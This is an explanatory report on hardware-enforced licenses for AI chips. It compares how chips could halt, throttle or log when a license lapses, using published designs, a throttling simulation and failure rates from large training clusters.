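# What an AI chip should do when its usage license runs out or cannot be renewed

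## How a chip license works and why a renewal can fail

AI chips are processors that do the arithmetic for AI models, and data centers link thousands of them to train a large model or run one for its users. Once a chip leaves the factory, its maker and the governments concerned have little practical control over where it goes or what it computes. Several groups of researchers have proposed changing this with licenses. Each license is a signed digital message that lets one particular chip do a stated amount of work or run for a stated time. When the license runs out, the chip needs a new one, and the designers must decide in advance what the chip does if none arrives. It could stop, slow down, keep running for a while, or keep running and leave a record.

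A chip license is a file that the chip itself reads. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from an export license, which is a government's legal permission to sell a chip abroad. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compares a chip license to the product key that unlocks paid software.

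### What licenses are for, and who would sign them

The most immediate purpose of chip licenses is export control. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but customs rules can't control a chip once a middleman has resold it. CNAS noted in January 2024 that smugglers were already moving AI chips and might soon move many more. If a chip needs a new license every few weeks, a thief or the buyer of a smuggled chip has to apply for one under false pretenses or go without.

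A second purpose of licensing is to control what lawful owners do with their chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a "flexHEG", a secure processor enclosed with the AI chip that enforces agreed rules on its use. One rule could require a license for very large training runs. A developer would get the license after passing an audit, and the authority could revoke it by not renewing it. The same paper notes that requiring a license for any use of the chip at all would amount to a remote off-switch. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) adds that regulators could withhold all licenses if an AI system turned out to have very dangerous capabilities. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that governments require new chips to securely attest their location in order to function, which comes close to a license that is renewed only if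 the chip reports its location.

The issuer is the person or body whose cryptographic key signs the licenses. Proposals differ on who that should be. CNAS allows for the chip's manufacturer or a regulator. Petrie argues against the manufacturer, which would risk displeasing customers and attracting bad publicity whenever it refused a license, though its existing servers could still deliver licenses that a regulator has approved. For treaties, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers having the counterparty sign, so that one state's chips would need another state's approval to run. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026), which presents a formal model of how the people affected by an AI agent could jointly govern it, argues that whoever holds the signing key is the governing authority, regardless of who formally has that role.

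### The cycle

Petrie's design is about the simplest version of the cycle. The owner reads the device ID off each chip and sends the list to the issuer, by e-mail if necessary, with any details the issuer asks for about purpose and location. If the issuer approves, it writes and signs a small file for each chip. The file holds the device ID, a license ID and an allowance, which is the amount of work or running time the license grants (other authors call it a compute budget).

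A digital signature depends on two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The issuer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute the signature from the exact contents of the file. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. If even one digit of the file changes, the check fails, and the public key is of no practical help in making a new signature.

The signed file goes back to the owner, who loads it onto the chip. Much of the literature calls this "offline licensing" because the owner can use a physical drive instead of an internet connection. The chip then checks four things. The device ID must match its own. The license ID must be higher than any it has used before, so that the owner cannot load the same file twice. The allowance must be a sensible value, so a negative number is rejected. The signature must be valid under the issuer's public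 key, which is stored in the chip's firmware, the low-level software that starts it up.

If the file passes, the chip records the license ID as spent, adds the allowance to a meter and works normally while the meter counts down. Petrie's meter counts clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor, because every chip can count them and they track running time closely. Petrie's sample license grants 10^15 cycles, which would last a chip running at 1.65 gigahertz almost exactly a week. O'Gara and colleagues list other quantities a meter could measure, including arithmetic operations, energy and data moved to and from memory.

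Renewal means delivering the next license to the chip, before or after the old one runs out. A chip that stores several licenses can move from one to the next without a pause, but this also lets its owner stockpile licenses in case the issuer stops granting them. Petrie therefore suggests that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used up its old licenses before they grant more. Granting smaller allowances lets the issuer stop a chip sooner but requires more paperwork.

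A chip has to stop when it lacks approval, as a train does when the driver lets go of the dead man's handle. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) explains that sending an "off" signal only to the chips that should stop would fail, because no signal reliably reaches a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding and off the internet. But a chip that stops whenever approval is missing will also stop when the approval goes missing by accident.

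### How far the idea is from use

Chips that enforce such licenses against a determined owner are years away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) sorts 20 proposed mechanisms into four grades: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative. Mechanisms graded "requires R&D" are technically plausible but lack a working prototype. They include on-chip metering, hardware-enforced licensing, and hardware off-switches, which disable a chip that goes without periodic authorization. Remote disablement, which slows or stops chips already in the field by withholding their licenses, has the same grade. Ansari also rates it "speculative" politically, because many states would not accept that someone abroad could switch off their computers.

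These grades rest on published work, and Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed, so a chip firm may privately be further along than they indicate. Even so, CNAS estimated that the engineering would take the leading firms 18 months to four years, and Ansari cites a further four years before enough chips in use would have the mechanism.

Petrie was more hopeful in 2024 and thought that a firmware update could bring licensing to existing chips within a year. This view is closer to Ansari's than it looks, because Petrie concedes that the firmware version is open to physical attack, and Ansari rates licensing that builds on today's commercial security features as near-term. No existing version could withstand a hostile state that has physical access to the chip.

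There is also little commercial practice to draw on. O'Gara and colleagues point to Intel On Demand, which sold customers licenses to unlock extra functions of a processor they already owned. Intel archived the project's code repository in November 2025 and is winding the program down, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*.

### Four causes of a lapse

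A license lapses when it runs out and the chip has no valid successor to it. This can come about in four ways.

The most ordinary reason a license runs out is that the chip has used up its allowance and nobody asked for more in time, perhaps because someone forgot or a job ran longer than planned. In Petrie's firmware design, a power cut also leaves the chip without a license, because the chip loses the unused part when it switches off.

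In the second case, the owner requests a renewal, but the request or the reply never arrives. Petrie lists cutting the connection between chips and issuer as one of the attacks to plan for, and recommends licenses that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as backups. In the extreme case, if an attacker destroyed every copy of the issuer's private key, no one could ever sign another license, and the chips would be permanently useless.

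In the third case, the issuer refuses to renew the license. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes licensing as a pause button for AI development. It lists the expected reasons for refusal: someone has moved the chip to a prohibited country, the owner has links to a barred party, or the export rules have changed. An issuer may also refuse because it wants something from the owner.

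The fourth cause is a wrong response from the issuer's system. The system may have dropped a device ID from its database or signed with the wrong key. Errors can also arise if renewal depends on a location check, which estimates a chip's distance from servers at known places by timing its replies. O'Gara and colleagues note that a regulator could assume a chip that replies slowly is somewhere forbidden. Delays from a congested network would then be mistaken for signs of smuggling. They list the rate of such false alarms, and the disruption to users, as an open research problem. The system can also make the opposite error and renew a chip that it should have cut off.

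The first three causes leave the chip in the same state, with the meter at zero and no valid license in memory. Petrie's chip sends the same error message, that it has no license and needs one, whether a clerk forgot the renewal, a cable broke or the issuer refused. Only the fourth cause may leave a trace, such as a license with an invalid signature, but the chip cannot distinguish this from a forgery.

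A chip that cannot renew its license has no reliable way to determine whether the issuer's server is down or the chip has been stolen. The issuer could send a signed notice of refusal, but the chip gets its messages through whoever holds it, and a thief would not pass that notice on. A signed notice that the server is down and the chip may keep running would itself be a license, and it would have to come from the issuer that nobody can reach. The chip could test whether the server responds, but anyone who holds the chip can unplug the network cable. The facts that distinguish an outage from a theft are outside the chip, in server logs and police reports. A designer therefore cannot make the chip stop when it is stolen but keep working when the server is down, and any extra running time allowed for an outage is also available to a thief.

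### What the chip can do

A halted chip does no computation until it receives a valid license, while a throttled chip keeps working at reduced speed until then. O'Gara and colleagues use "throttling action" for both, but this report distinguishes them. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) rejects complete shutdown as too drastic for many threats, partly because it would disrupt every other job on the same system. With logging only, the chip works normally, and a record or report of the lapse goes to people who can act on it.

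A grace period is a fixed time after the license lapses during which the chip still runs at full speed. It can come before halting or throttling. A chip's hold-out time is how long it can run at full speed once renewals stop, which equals its remaining allowance plus the grace period. For example, a chip with two days of allowance left and a one-day grace period can run at full speed for three days.

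Security engineers say a system fails closed if it blocks use when it cannot check authorization, and fails open if it allows use. A chip that halts when its license lapses fails closed, and one that only logs the lapse fails open. Throttling falls between the two, and is closer to failing closed the more it slows the chip. A chip with a grace period before a halt fails open at first and closed afterwards.

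Comparing these responses requires knowing how much lawful work each one stops, how much unlicensed work it lets through, and how much leverage it gives the issuer. This report measures the first two in chip-days, where one chip-day is the work one chip does in a day at full speed. Petrie says a secure design should prevent unauthorized use of chips in large numbers and should not itself become a means of blocking legitimate use. Leverage is harder to measure. It depends on how soon and how badly a refusal harms the owner, and on whether the owner can turn to anyone else. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* traces this leverage to the fact that a license is a decision about one owner at a time, whereas a rule that applies to every chip alike gives its author little arbitrary power over any one owner.

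### An example cluster

In this example, 10,000 chips run a single synchronized training job, which means that at each step every chip computes its share, exchanges results with the others and waits for the slowest before continuing. This is a mid-sized cluster by the standards of the field. O'Gara and colleagues give more than 100,000 chips as an example of what a frontier developer uses. Each chip holds a seven-day license, for a total of 70,000 chip-days, and the owner renews all the licenses at the moment they expire, with none in reserve.

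Three things can happen to this cluster. In event A, the issuer's server goes down for three days, starting at any point in the seven days. In event B, thieves take 1,000 of the chips, and the issuer stops renewing their licenses once it learns of the theft. In event C, the issuer declines to renew for an owner who has broken no rule and still has all 10,000 chips. The issuer refuses to renew in both B and C, and the only difference is whether the refusal is justified.

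## Halting: two designs for a chip that stops without a license

Halting is the strictest response to a lapse, and Petrie has written two detailed designs for it. His 2024 design is a firmware update for existing chips, and his 2025 design needs chips with new circuits that nobody has made yet. In both, the chip halts when its allowance reaches zero. The designs differ in what the owner can store, how a license reaches the chip and what happens after a power cut. These details largely determine how much lawful work is lost when a chip halts.

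### The firmware design of 2024

The 2024 design is a loop. When the chip starts up, it confirms that its firmware is genuine and then searches its permanent memory for an unused license. It checks the device ID, the license ID, the allowance and the signature, marks the license as spent and adds the allowance to the meter. It then works while the meter counts down. At zero it halts and searches again. If it finds another valid license, it resumes work. Otherwise it sends its error message and waits.

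Petrie's sample license of 10^15 clock cycles lasts a week at 1.65 gigahertz but would last 6.8 days at 1.7 gigahertz. If two chips load identical licenses at the same moment, a 3% difference in clock speed can make the licenses run out five hours apart, which matters once thousands of chips have to work in step.

A chip with ten spare weekly licenses stored can run for more than two months without contact with the issuer, and its owner would not notice a server failure of a few days. But if the issuer decides to cut the owner off, the chip will run for another ten to eleven weeks. Asking for proof of use helps only if the issuer does it from the start, since the issuer cannot recall licenses the owner already has.

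The chip also needs a record of spent licenses that the owner cannot erase. Petrie suggests eFuses, tiny fuses on the chip that cannot be restored once blown. He guesses that a current chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. If each weekly license uses one fuse, 100 fuses last just under two years. Petrie proposes making each license larger to use fewer fuses, but the issuer's refusal to renew would then take longer to have an effect.

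For chips without suitable memory, Petrie offers a variant. Each time the chip starts up, it sends the issuer a request containing random data, and it works only after receiving a signed reply. His second design builds on this idea.

### The circuit design of 2025

The 2025 design replaces the single check in firmware with thousands of "security blocks", small circuits spread across the chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data. Petrie estimates fewer than 40,000 transistors per block, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100 AI chip.

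Every block has its own allowance, which is zero when the chip is switched on. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce because it is used only once, and the chip passes it to the issuer, probably through the owner. The issuer signs a license valid only for that nonce. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring and raises its allowance. Each operation then reduces the allowance by one, and when it reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

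The fresh nonce changes what an owner can stockpile. In the 2024 design, the issuer can sign a year of licenses in advance because it needs only the device ID and a rising license number. In the 2025 design, nobody can sign a license until the block has produced its nonce, so an owner cannot collect licenses for future use. An owner could still build up a reserve by renewing early, since each valid license adds to the allowance, but that reserve would be stored in the blocks' meters and lost when the power goes off.

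If the allowance is split among thousands of blocks and each block counts its own operations, a busy block runs out before an idle one, and the chip works properly only until its busiest block runs out. Petrie does not discuss this problem, but notes that a fault in any local part of the chip would make the whole computation faulty. That is useful against a thief, but a lawful owner would much rather have the chip stop cleanly than return wrong numbers because a few of its blocks have run out.

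### When licenses cannot get through

Petrie's backups are satellite links and hand delivery if the connection between chips and issuer is down for longer than the licenses last. Hand delivery is harder in his 2025 design than in his 2024 one. In the 2024 design, the issuer can prepare a file without hearing from the chip, and a courier can then bring it. In the 2025 design, someone must first carry the chip's nonces to the issuer and then carry the licenses back. If the chip loses power in between, its blocks generate new nonces and the licenses in transit won't work. The amount of data isn't an obstacle, since the nonces take up roughly 10 kilobytes per chip, or 100 megabytes for the example cluster of 10,000 chips.

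The number of signatures is more demanding. In a side calculation, Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks per chip, so the issuer would have to sign ten million licenses whenever the example cluster renews. It would have to do so at short notice if the whole site had just come back from a power cut.

Losing every signing key would disable the chips for good, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several distant places. The risk is greater in his newer design, where the public key is part of the circuit and cannot change after manufacture. The 2024 design keeps the public key in the firmware, so the manufacturer could in principle release an update with a new issuer's key. This would make the chips usable again, but it also means that the manufacturer ultimately decides who the issuer is.

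### Losing power

In both designs, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its allowance. Petrie explains that preserving the allowance in the 2024 design would require memory that only the chip can rewrite.

Forfeiting the remaining allowance when a chip loses power is useful against theft. A chip cannot distinguish a failed server from an unplugged network cable, but it loses power when somebody pulls it out of a rack. An outage at the issuer leaves the power on, so the chip continues on its remaining allowance. In event B, thieves take 1,000 chips with an average of half a week left on their licenses. If the allowance survived the move, they would get 3,500 chip-days of unlicensed work. With forfeiture they get none, unless they can obtain new licenses before the issuer learns of the theft.

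In the 2024 design, stored licenses undo this forfeiture. They are unused, issued for that chip and kept in permanent memory, so they still work when the thieves restore power. One spare weekly license for each of the 1,000 chips would give the thieves 7,000 chip-days of use. The forfeiture also doesn't stop a government that seizes a data center with the machines running, or an owner who has lost the right to use the chips but leaves them on.

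The protection also burdens lawful owners, who lose permission whenever they switch a chip off. They lose only permission, which the issuer can replace at no cost, but the chip is idle until the replacement arrives. The owner could lose less by storing seven one-day licenses instead of one weekly license, but 100 fuses would then last little more than three months. Some of Petrie's additional circuits also have a limited supply of licenses. One type, which avoids cryptography, reveals part of a stored secret with each license. He budgets about 100 licenses over five years, "assuming the chips are not frequently reset". Monthly renewals use 60, leaving 40 for restarts, or eight a year.

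A false alarm can have the same effect as a power cut. In the 2024 design, a chip might discard its remaining allowance if its meters disagree, and in the 2025 design, a circuit that detects electrical interference could reset the count. Neither paper estimates how often this would happen to an honest owner.

### How often large clusters restart

Whether eight restarts a year is enough depends on how often real machines fail. Several operators have published figures for clusters of GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common type of AI chip). *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers two training jobs on 9,600 GPUs, close to the size of the example cluster. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes jobs at Meta. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) covers a much smaller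 cluster, managed with Lablup's software, that trained a Korean language model in late 2025. The last column of the table scales each rate proportionally to a cluster of 10,000 chips, with eight chips to a server.

| Source | Chips | Published rate | Scaled to 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, three-month job | 9,600 | 175 incidents | 2 a day |
| Wan and colleagues, one-month job | 9,600 | 125 incidents | 4 a day |
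| Salpekar and colleagues, recurring job | about 32,000 | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day | 3 a day |
| Salpekar and colleagues, estimate | 100,000 | one failure every 18 minutes | 8 a day |
| Lablup | 480 | one abnormal end every 56 hours | 9 a day |

The counts are not strictly comparable. ByteDance's include planned changes to the code, for example, and Lablup's cluster used a new generation of hardware. Still, a job on 10,000 chips will probably stop between two and nine times a day.

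Most of these stops leave most of the chips powered on. In the ByteDance system, Wan and colleagues explain, operators replace the suspect machines with spares that are already running and leave the rest as they were. For the faulty chips themselves, NVIDIA's *Error Recovery and Response Flags* distinguishes faults after which the user can start a new process from those that require a reset of the GPU or a reboot of the whole server. Lablup sorts its error codes the same way. Of the ten GPU failures that it traced to a particular machine and time, three had codes that require a reboot, five a GPU reset, and two only a software restart.

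Petrie's papers don't specify which of these would wipe the meter. A reset or a reboot can restart a chip without interrupting its electricity supply. If every reset counts, eight of Lablup's ten failures would have erased some allowance, but perhaps none would have if only a true loss of power counts. A designer would have to choose, and would probably want every reset to count only if thieves could otherwise preserve the allowance. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) reports that staff at Delta, an American research supercomputer, reset a whole server when one GPU needs it, so under that rule the healthy chips in the server would lose their allowances too. Waiting for running jobs to finish, maintenance and rebooting can together take up to 48 hours at Delta.

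Faults rarely cause a typical server to restart. Salpekar and colleagues measured a rate equivalent to 0.84 interruptions per server per year, well within Petrie's budget of eight. The faults are concentrated in a few bad machines. One of Lablup's servers failed three times in six weeks. Planned work adds more restarts, since large operators are always updating something. Meta (2024) describes upgrading its machines gradually because taking them all down at once would be infeasible at its size.

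Each of these restarts stalls a synchronized job, because all its chips wait for the one that lacks a license. System reboots and operating-system faults (which the operators usually cleared by rebooting) account for 11% of the interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues list. In Lablup's small sample, 30% of interruptions required a reboot. At three interruptions a day, the example cluster would therefore have a reboot every one to three days. If each reboot wiped the meter and a new license took an hour to arrive, the cluster would lose 1% to 4% of its working time. Licenses approved by e-mail, which Petrie mentions as the simplest method, would be far too slow. Owners would need automatic renewal within minutes, or spare machines that are switched on and already licensed.

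### A three-day outage

In event A, the issuer's server goes down for three days, starting at a random point in the example cluster's seven-day license period. The licenses expire during the outage if it starts in the last three days of the period, which has a probability of 3/7, or 43%. If it starts earlier, the server is back in time to renew them.

The cluster then stands idle from expiry until the server returns. This lasts between zero and three days, and 1.5 days on average, a loss of 15,000 chip-days. Including outages that cause no idle time, the average loss is 3/7 of this, or about 6,400 chip-days per outage. In general, an outage of D days idles the cluster for D²/(2L) days on average if it is no longer than the license period of L days. A longer outage always idles the cluster, for D − L/2 days on average.

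Longer licenses reduce this loss, but they also let the chip run longer after a refusal:

| License period | Average lawful loss in event A | Average unlicensed work in event B if the allowance survived a power cut | Longest running time after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 25,000 chip-days | 500 chip-days | 1 day |
| 7 days | 6,400 chip-days | 3,500 chip-days | 7 days |
| 30 days | 1,500 chip-days | 15,000 chip-days | 30 days |

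Forfeiture reduces the third column to zero for thieves who have to unplug the chips and have no stored licenses. The 2025 design therefore lets the issuer grant longer licenses to protect lawful owners against outages without giving these thieves any more computing. In exchange, the issuer has weaker control over owners who still have their chips plugged in. In event C, an innocent owner with seven-day licenses has half a week on average before the cluster stops, and then loses 10,000 chip-days every day.

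In the 2024 design, one spare license per chip would prevent all of the loss in event A, because the cluster could run for at least seven days without the server. But the spares would give the thieves in event B 7,000 chip-days.

The figure of 43% assumes that nothing else goes wrong during the outage. A chip that loses power while the license server is down cannot restart until the server is back, even if its license had six days left. The owner also cannot license a newly installed replacement during the outage. In ByteDance's three-month job, 143 of the 175 incidents ended with the removal of one or more machines, an average of about five removals every three days. Wan and colleagues choose the number of spares to cover 99% of cases of simultaneous failure, which gave four for a job on 1,024 machines. They normally refill the pool as they use it. During a three-day outage they could refill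 it only with machines that already had a valid license, and a synchronized job could well stop because it was one machine short.

### Staggered expiry dates

It seems prudent to spread the expiry dates over the week, so that an outage never stops all the chips at once. For chips that work independently, this makes the loss predictable, at close to 6,400 chip-days for every three-day outage. With a common expiry date, most three-day outages would cause no loss, but the worst would lose up to 30,000 chip-days.

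Staggering expiry dates greatly increases the losses for a synchronized job. If 10,000 expiry dates are spread evenly over seven days, one chip's license runs out about every minute. The first lapse stops the whole job almost as soon as the server fails, and the job stays down for the full three days of the outage. Each outage loses 30,000 chip-days, nearly five times the average with a common expiry date. Chips in the 2024 design would drift toward this pattern even if nobody intended it, because their meters count cycles and their clock speeds differ.

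Lablup describes a large training job that was held up by a few unlicensed machines. The job needed 60 servers at once, but nobody had renewed the GPU licenses after a hardware replacement, so some servers could not join the pool and automatic restarts failed for hours. Lablup solved the problem by switching to floating licenses, which any machine can draw from a common stock. Chip licenses like Petrie's cannot float because each is tied to one chip, so that a stolen chip cannot use another chip's license.

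A training job can be built to keep running after it loses some of its chips. Salpekar and colleagues divide the cluster into replicas, groups of chips that each hold a complete copy of the model and train it on different data. If a chip fails, only its replica drops out and the others continue. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this design cut the stall after a failure from ten minutes to three, which would raise the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%.

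Replicas help with licenses only if all the chips in a replica expire together. Suppose the example cluster has ten replicas of 1,000 chips. If expiry dates are scattered at random, some chip in every replica will lapse within the first hour or so of an outage, and the whole job stops as before. If each replica's chips share an expiry date and the replicas expire on different days, a three-day outage stops four or five of the ten replicas for a day and a half each. The job slows down instead of stopping, and the average loss is back at 6,400 chip-days.

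Even a routine renewal has to be quick. Meta's system treats a GPU as failed if it has not responded for 60 seconds, so a chip that halts when its license runs out and takes two minutes to load the next one would set off a recovery.

### Saving work before the halt

Neither of Petrie's papers discusses saving work before the chip halts, or whether a job could resume where it stopped once a license arrives. The 2024 chip halts at zero and only then checks for another license. The 2025 blocks stop just as abruptly, and since some of them may control data routing, a halted chip might be unable even to copy out the contents of its memory.

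Training jobs already have some protection because they regularly save checkpoints, copies of the model's state from which they can restart. A sudden halt destroys the work done since the last checkpoint. In the main phase of the training that Lablup studied, checkpoints were 2.2 hours apart, and a run that ended abnormally lost 0.98 hours of work on average. For the example cluster, that would be about 400 chip-days. Reloading took another 33 minutes on average, which would add about 230 chip-days. Meta's 100,000-GPU system saves every 100 steps, and each step takes about 20 seconds. Saving that often would reduce the example cluster's average loss of work to about 120 chip-days.

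Saving more often reduces the lost work to almost nothing. Wan and colleagues save after every training step, which slows training by less than 0.9%. They store the copies in the host machines' ordinary memory and disks, which a halted AI chip would not affect.

A designer could achieve much the same with a warning. Lablup's checkpoints took 18 to 32 seconds to write, so a signal one minute before the meter reached zero would leave enough time for a final save, which would use less than four chip-days on the example cluster. The minute would come out of the existing allowance, so a thief would gain nothing. Without the signal, the owner could not easily schedule this save, because the time of expiry depends on clock speed in the 2024 design and on each block's workload in the 2025 design, and neither paper describes a way for the owner to read the meter.

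## Throttling: a 1% fallback and a simulated slowdown

A chip that slows down when its license lapses does not need a warning signal, because it can still save its work afterwards. A 2024 report on hardware-enabled governance mechanisms by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, includes an early version of this idea. As Ansari describes their scheme, a GPU falls back to 1% of its computing performance when its license expires. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* allows either an automatic shutdown or a severe slowdown once a chip has used up its licensed budget.

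The severity of the slowdown matters a great deal. At 1% of normal speed, a one-minute task takes 100 minutes, and a thief needs a hundred chips to match one running at full speed. At 20%, the task takes five minutes and the thief needs five chips.

Kulp and colleagues also suggest measuring use with hardware counters. Nvidia's H100 already has them for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, data traffic and power, and extra logic could cap these counts at a maximum set by the license. If the cap applied to each second of running time, the chip might work for ten milliseconds and sit idle for the rest, leaving about 1% of its capacity for any kind of job. Ansari considers this the cheapest way to meter use and the weakest against a determined attacker. Nvidia built the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them.

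### Intel On Demand

The RAND report likens its scheme to Intel On Demand, the paid unlocking of extra processor functions, which Ansari describes as commercially viable. TweakTown, a technology news site, reported that customers could pay a one-time fee or choose a pay-per-use plan, which is closer to a chip license. Intel's documentation also describes how the processor can prove its records to an outsider, using a "state certificate" and a "meter certificate". Judging by their names, these cover which functions the customer has unlocked and how much the customer has used them.

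Intel therefore had several parts of a licensing scheme in a commercial product, but its case is only partly similar to the 1% fallback. An Intel customer who did not pay for the extra functions still had a working processor, whereas the owner of an AI chip throttled to 1% has lost nearly everything they paid for and so has a much stronger reason to break the lock. Intel was also dealing with business customers, and a broken lock would have cost it a fee.

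The description "commercially viable" is also out of date, because Intel is winding the program down. The wind-down is weak evidence against the technology, since customers may have disliked paying again for circuits they already owned.

### The Princeton simulation

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, a July 2026 study by Haiyue Ma and three colleagues at Princeton, is the most detailed work on how to slow an AI chip. They simulated an Nvidia A100, a data-center GPU, cycle by cycle as it ran the main calculations of three language models: DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. They cut one resource at a time, down to one eighth of its normal level, or raised a delay, up to eight times normal.

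A language model answers a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it reads the whole prompt at once. The chip multiplies large matrices and reuses each piece of data many times, so it needs fast arithmetic and nearby memory to hold the data. In the second, called decode, the model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip fetches a large part of the model from memory but does little arithmetic with it, so it spends much of its time waiting for data.

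Both phases depend on the L2 cache, a fast memory that all the chip's cores share and that sits between them and the larger, slower main memory. The study found that shrinking this cache to one eighth of its size cut prefill speed by 80% and decode speed by only 3%. With a smaller cache, prefill has to fetch the same data from main memory repeatedly, whereas decode reuses so little data that the change barely affects it. Making the cache eight times slower to respond had the opposite effect, cutting decode speed by 80% and prefill speed by 3%. The delay slows decode more because the cores, unlike in prefill, have little other work to do while they wait.

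Ma and colleagues chose four controls from ten candidates. Two of them limit how often the cache can reply and how many sections of "shared memory", a small memory inside each core, can work at once. Flip-flops, in the fourth column, are circuits that store one bit each.

| Control at its strongest setting | Loss of prefill speed | Loss of decode speed | Added flip-flops | Time to settle in prefill |
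|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 | about 80,000 cycles |
| Slower cache | 3% | 80% | 10,680 | not applicable |
| Fewer cache replies | 66% | 19% | 10,400 | 5,000–7,000 cycles |
| Less access to shared memory | 63% | 17% | none | about 5,000 cycles |

The Princeton circuits add very little hardware. At a couple of dozen transistors per flip-flop, all the added flip-flops together use well under a million transistors. The 10,000 security blocks in Petrie's circuit design use up to 400 million, but they also check licenses, while the Princeton circuits only slow the chip down.

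The smaller cache takes longest to settle because the chip leaves old data in the disabled part until new data has replaced it. At 1,410 megahertz, 80,000 cycles take about 57 microseconds, not the 50 milliseconds or so that the paper gives. Either would be fast enough for a license that lasts days.

To measure side effects, the study ran six programs unrelated to language models, including scientific computing and graphics programs. The four controls generally slowed these programs far less than they slowed the language models, with one clear exception, a scientific simulation that also relies on shared memory. By contrast, switching off some of the chip's cores slowed nearly every program.

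### From a dangerous model to a lapsed license

Ma and colleagues wanted to contain a dangerous AI model, so they sought controls that affect some work and spare the rest. If a model began to misbehave, the chip could slow it down while people investigated and other programs carried on. A license issuer wants nearly the opposite, a slowdown that affects all work, because a thief could choose to run whatever is spared.

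If a lapsed license only shrank the cache, 1,000 stolen chips could still decode as fast as 970 licensed ones, but reading prompts would slow down much more. A chip that normally spends half its time reading prompts and half decoding would take about three times as long overall, so the 1,000 chips would do the work of about 330. If the lapse also slowed the cache, and the two effects multiplied, both phases would drop to about 19% of normal speed.

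Even then, the thief can adapt somewhat by changing the batch size, because the strength of each control depends on how many tokens the chip processes together. The slower cache works best at around 128 tokens and the other three controls at around 4,096. The slower cache and the other controls are equally strong somewhere between 512 and 1,024 tokens, so a designer would have to check what speed remains in that range.

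None of the controls comes close to RAND's 1%. The strongest single cut in the study, slowing the clock of the chip's internal network to one eighth of its normal speed, still left 13% of prefill speed and 41% of decode speed. Ma and colleagues set clock controls aside because these slow all kinds of work, but that is an advantage when a license has lapsed. To reach 1%, a designer could slow the clocks much further or make the chip pause most of the time.

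Combining controls might also help, though usually less than one would hope. Two cuts that each halve the speed would leave 25% if their effects multiplied. The study reports that most pairs leave more than this because both cuts choke the same path. A few pairs leave less: in prefill, for example, a smaller cache sends more requests to main memory, so slowing main memory as well does extra damage. The paper scores each pair by the logarithm of

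P(both) × P(normal) / (P(first) × P(second)),

where P is performance. It reads a positive score as extra slowdown, but the formula as printed gives a positive score when the pair slows the chip less than expected. The formula would fit the paper's reading if P were running time, which is probably what the researchers used, since it makes sense that most pairs overlap.

The evidence for all these slowdowns comes from simulation. Ma and colleagues used a real A100 only to measure how the programs use an unthrottled chip. They expect the same trends on newer GPUs but acknowledge that the exact figures may shift. They did not simulate training, the main focus of many licensing proposals. Training consists largely of big matrix multiplications, much like prefill, so the controls that slow prefill would probably slow training too.

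The study does not include a license either. A detector on the chip or a signed message from outside triggers the slowdown, and the study leaves the design of that trigger to others. Since a thief could block such a message, a licensed chip would have to be slow by default. The study also assumes that nobody can alter the chip's circuits, even with physical access to the chip. That may be reasonable against an AI model, which acts through software, but someone who has stolen 1,000 chips can ruin a few while looking for a way around the throttle and still have most of them left.

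### Stolen chips at reduced speed

In event B, thieves hold 1,000 chips whose licenses have lapsed. At 1% speed, these chips do as much work as 10 normal ones, and at 20% as much as 200. Throttled chips never stop, so this work adds up. At full speed, the thieves would get 3,500 chip-days in half a week. Getting the same amount takes almost a year at 1% and two and a half weeks at 20%.

| Speed after a lapse | Average lawful loss in event A | Unlicensed work in event B | Lawful loss in event C |
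|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (halt) | 6,430 chip-days per outage | none | 10,000 chip-days per day |
| 1% | 6,360 chip-days per outage | 10 chip-days per day | 9,900 chip-days per day |
| 20% | 5,140 chip-days per outage | 200 chip-days per day | 8,000 chip-days per day |
| 50% | 3,210 chip-days per outage | 500 chip-days per day | 5,000 chip-days per day |

The table assumes that all 10,000 lawful licenses expire together, and it counts stolen work only from the moment the licenses lapse.

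Measured in chip-days, throttling helps thieves more than it helps the lawful owner. At 20% of full speed, the owner saves about 1,290 chip-days in an average three-day outage, and the thieves gain that much in 6.4 days. They would take 6.4 days at any other speed too, because the owner's saving and the thieves' gain are both proportional to the speed. The thieves keep gaining for as long as the chips last, while the owner benefits only during an outage. Throttling would look better if the issuer's server failed every month and theft were very rare.

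The case for throttling therefore depends on what people can do with the remaining speed. Chips running at 1% speed are close to useless to thieves, who would have to house, power and cool 1,000 of them to get the work of ten. Most thieves would do better to rent ten. At 20% speed, the chips are well worth stealing. If smugglers moved 100,000 of them, the buyers would get the equivalent of 20,000 full-speed chips, twice the size of the example cluster.

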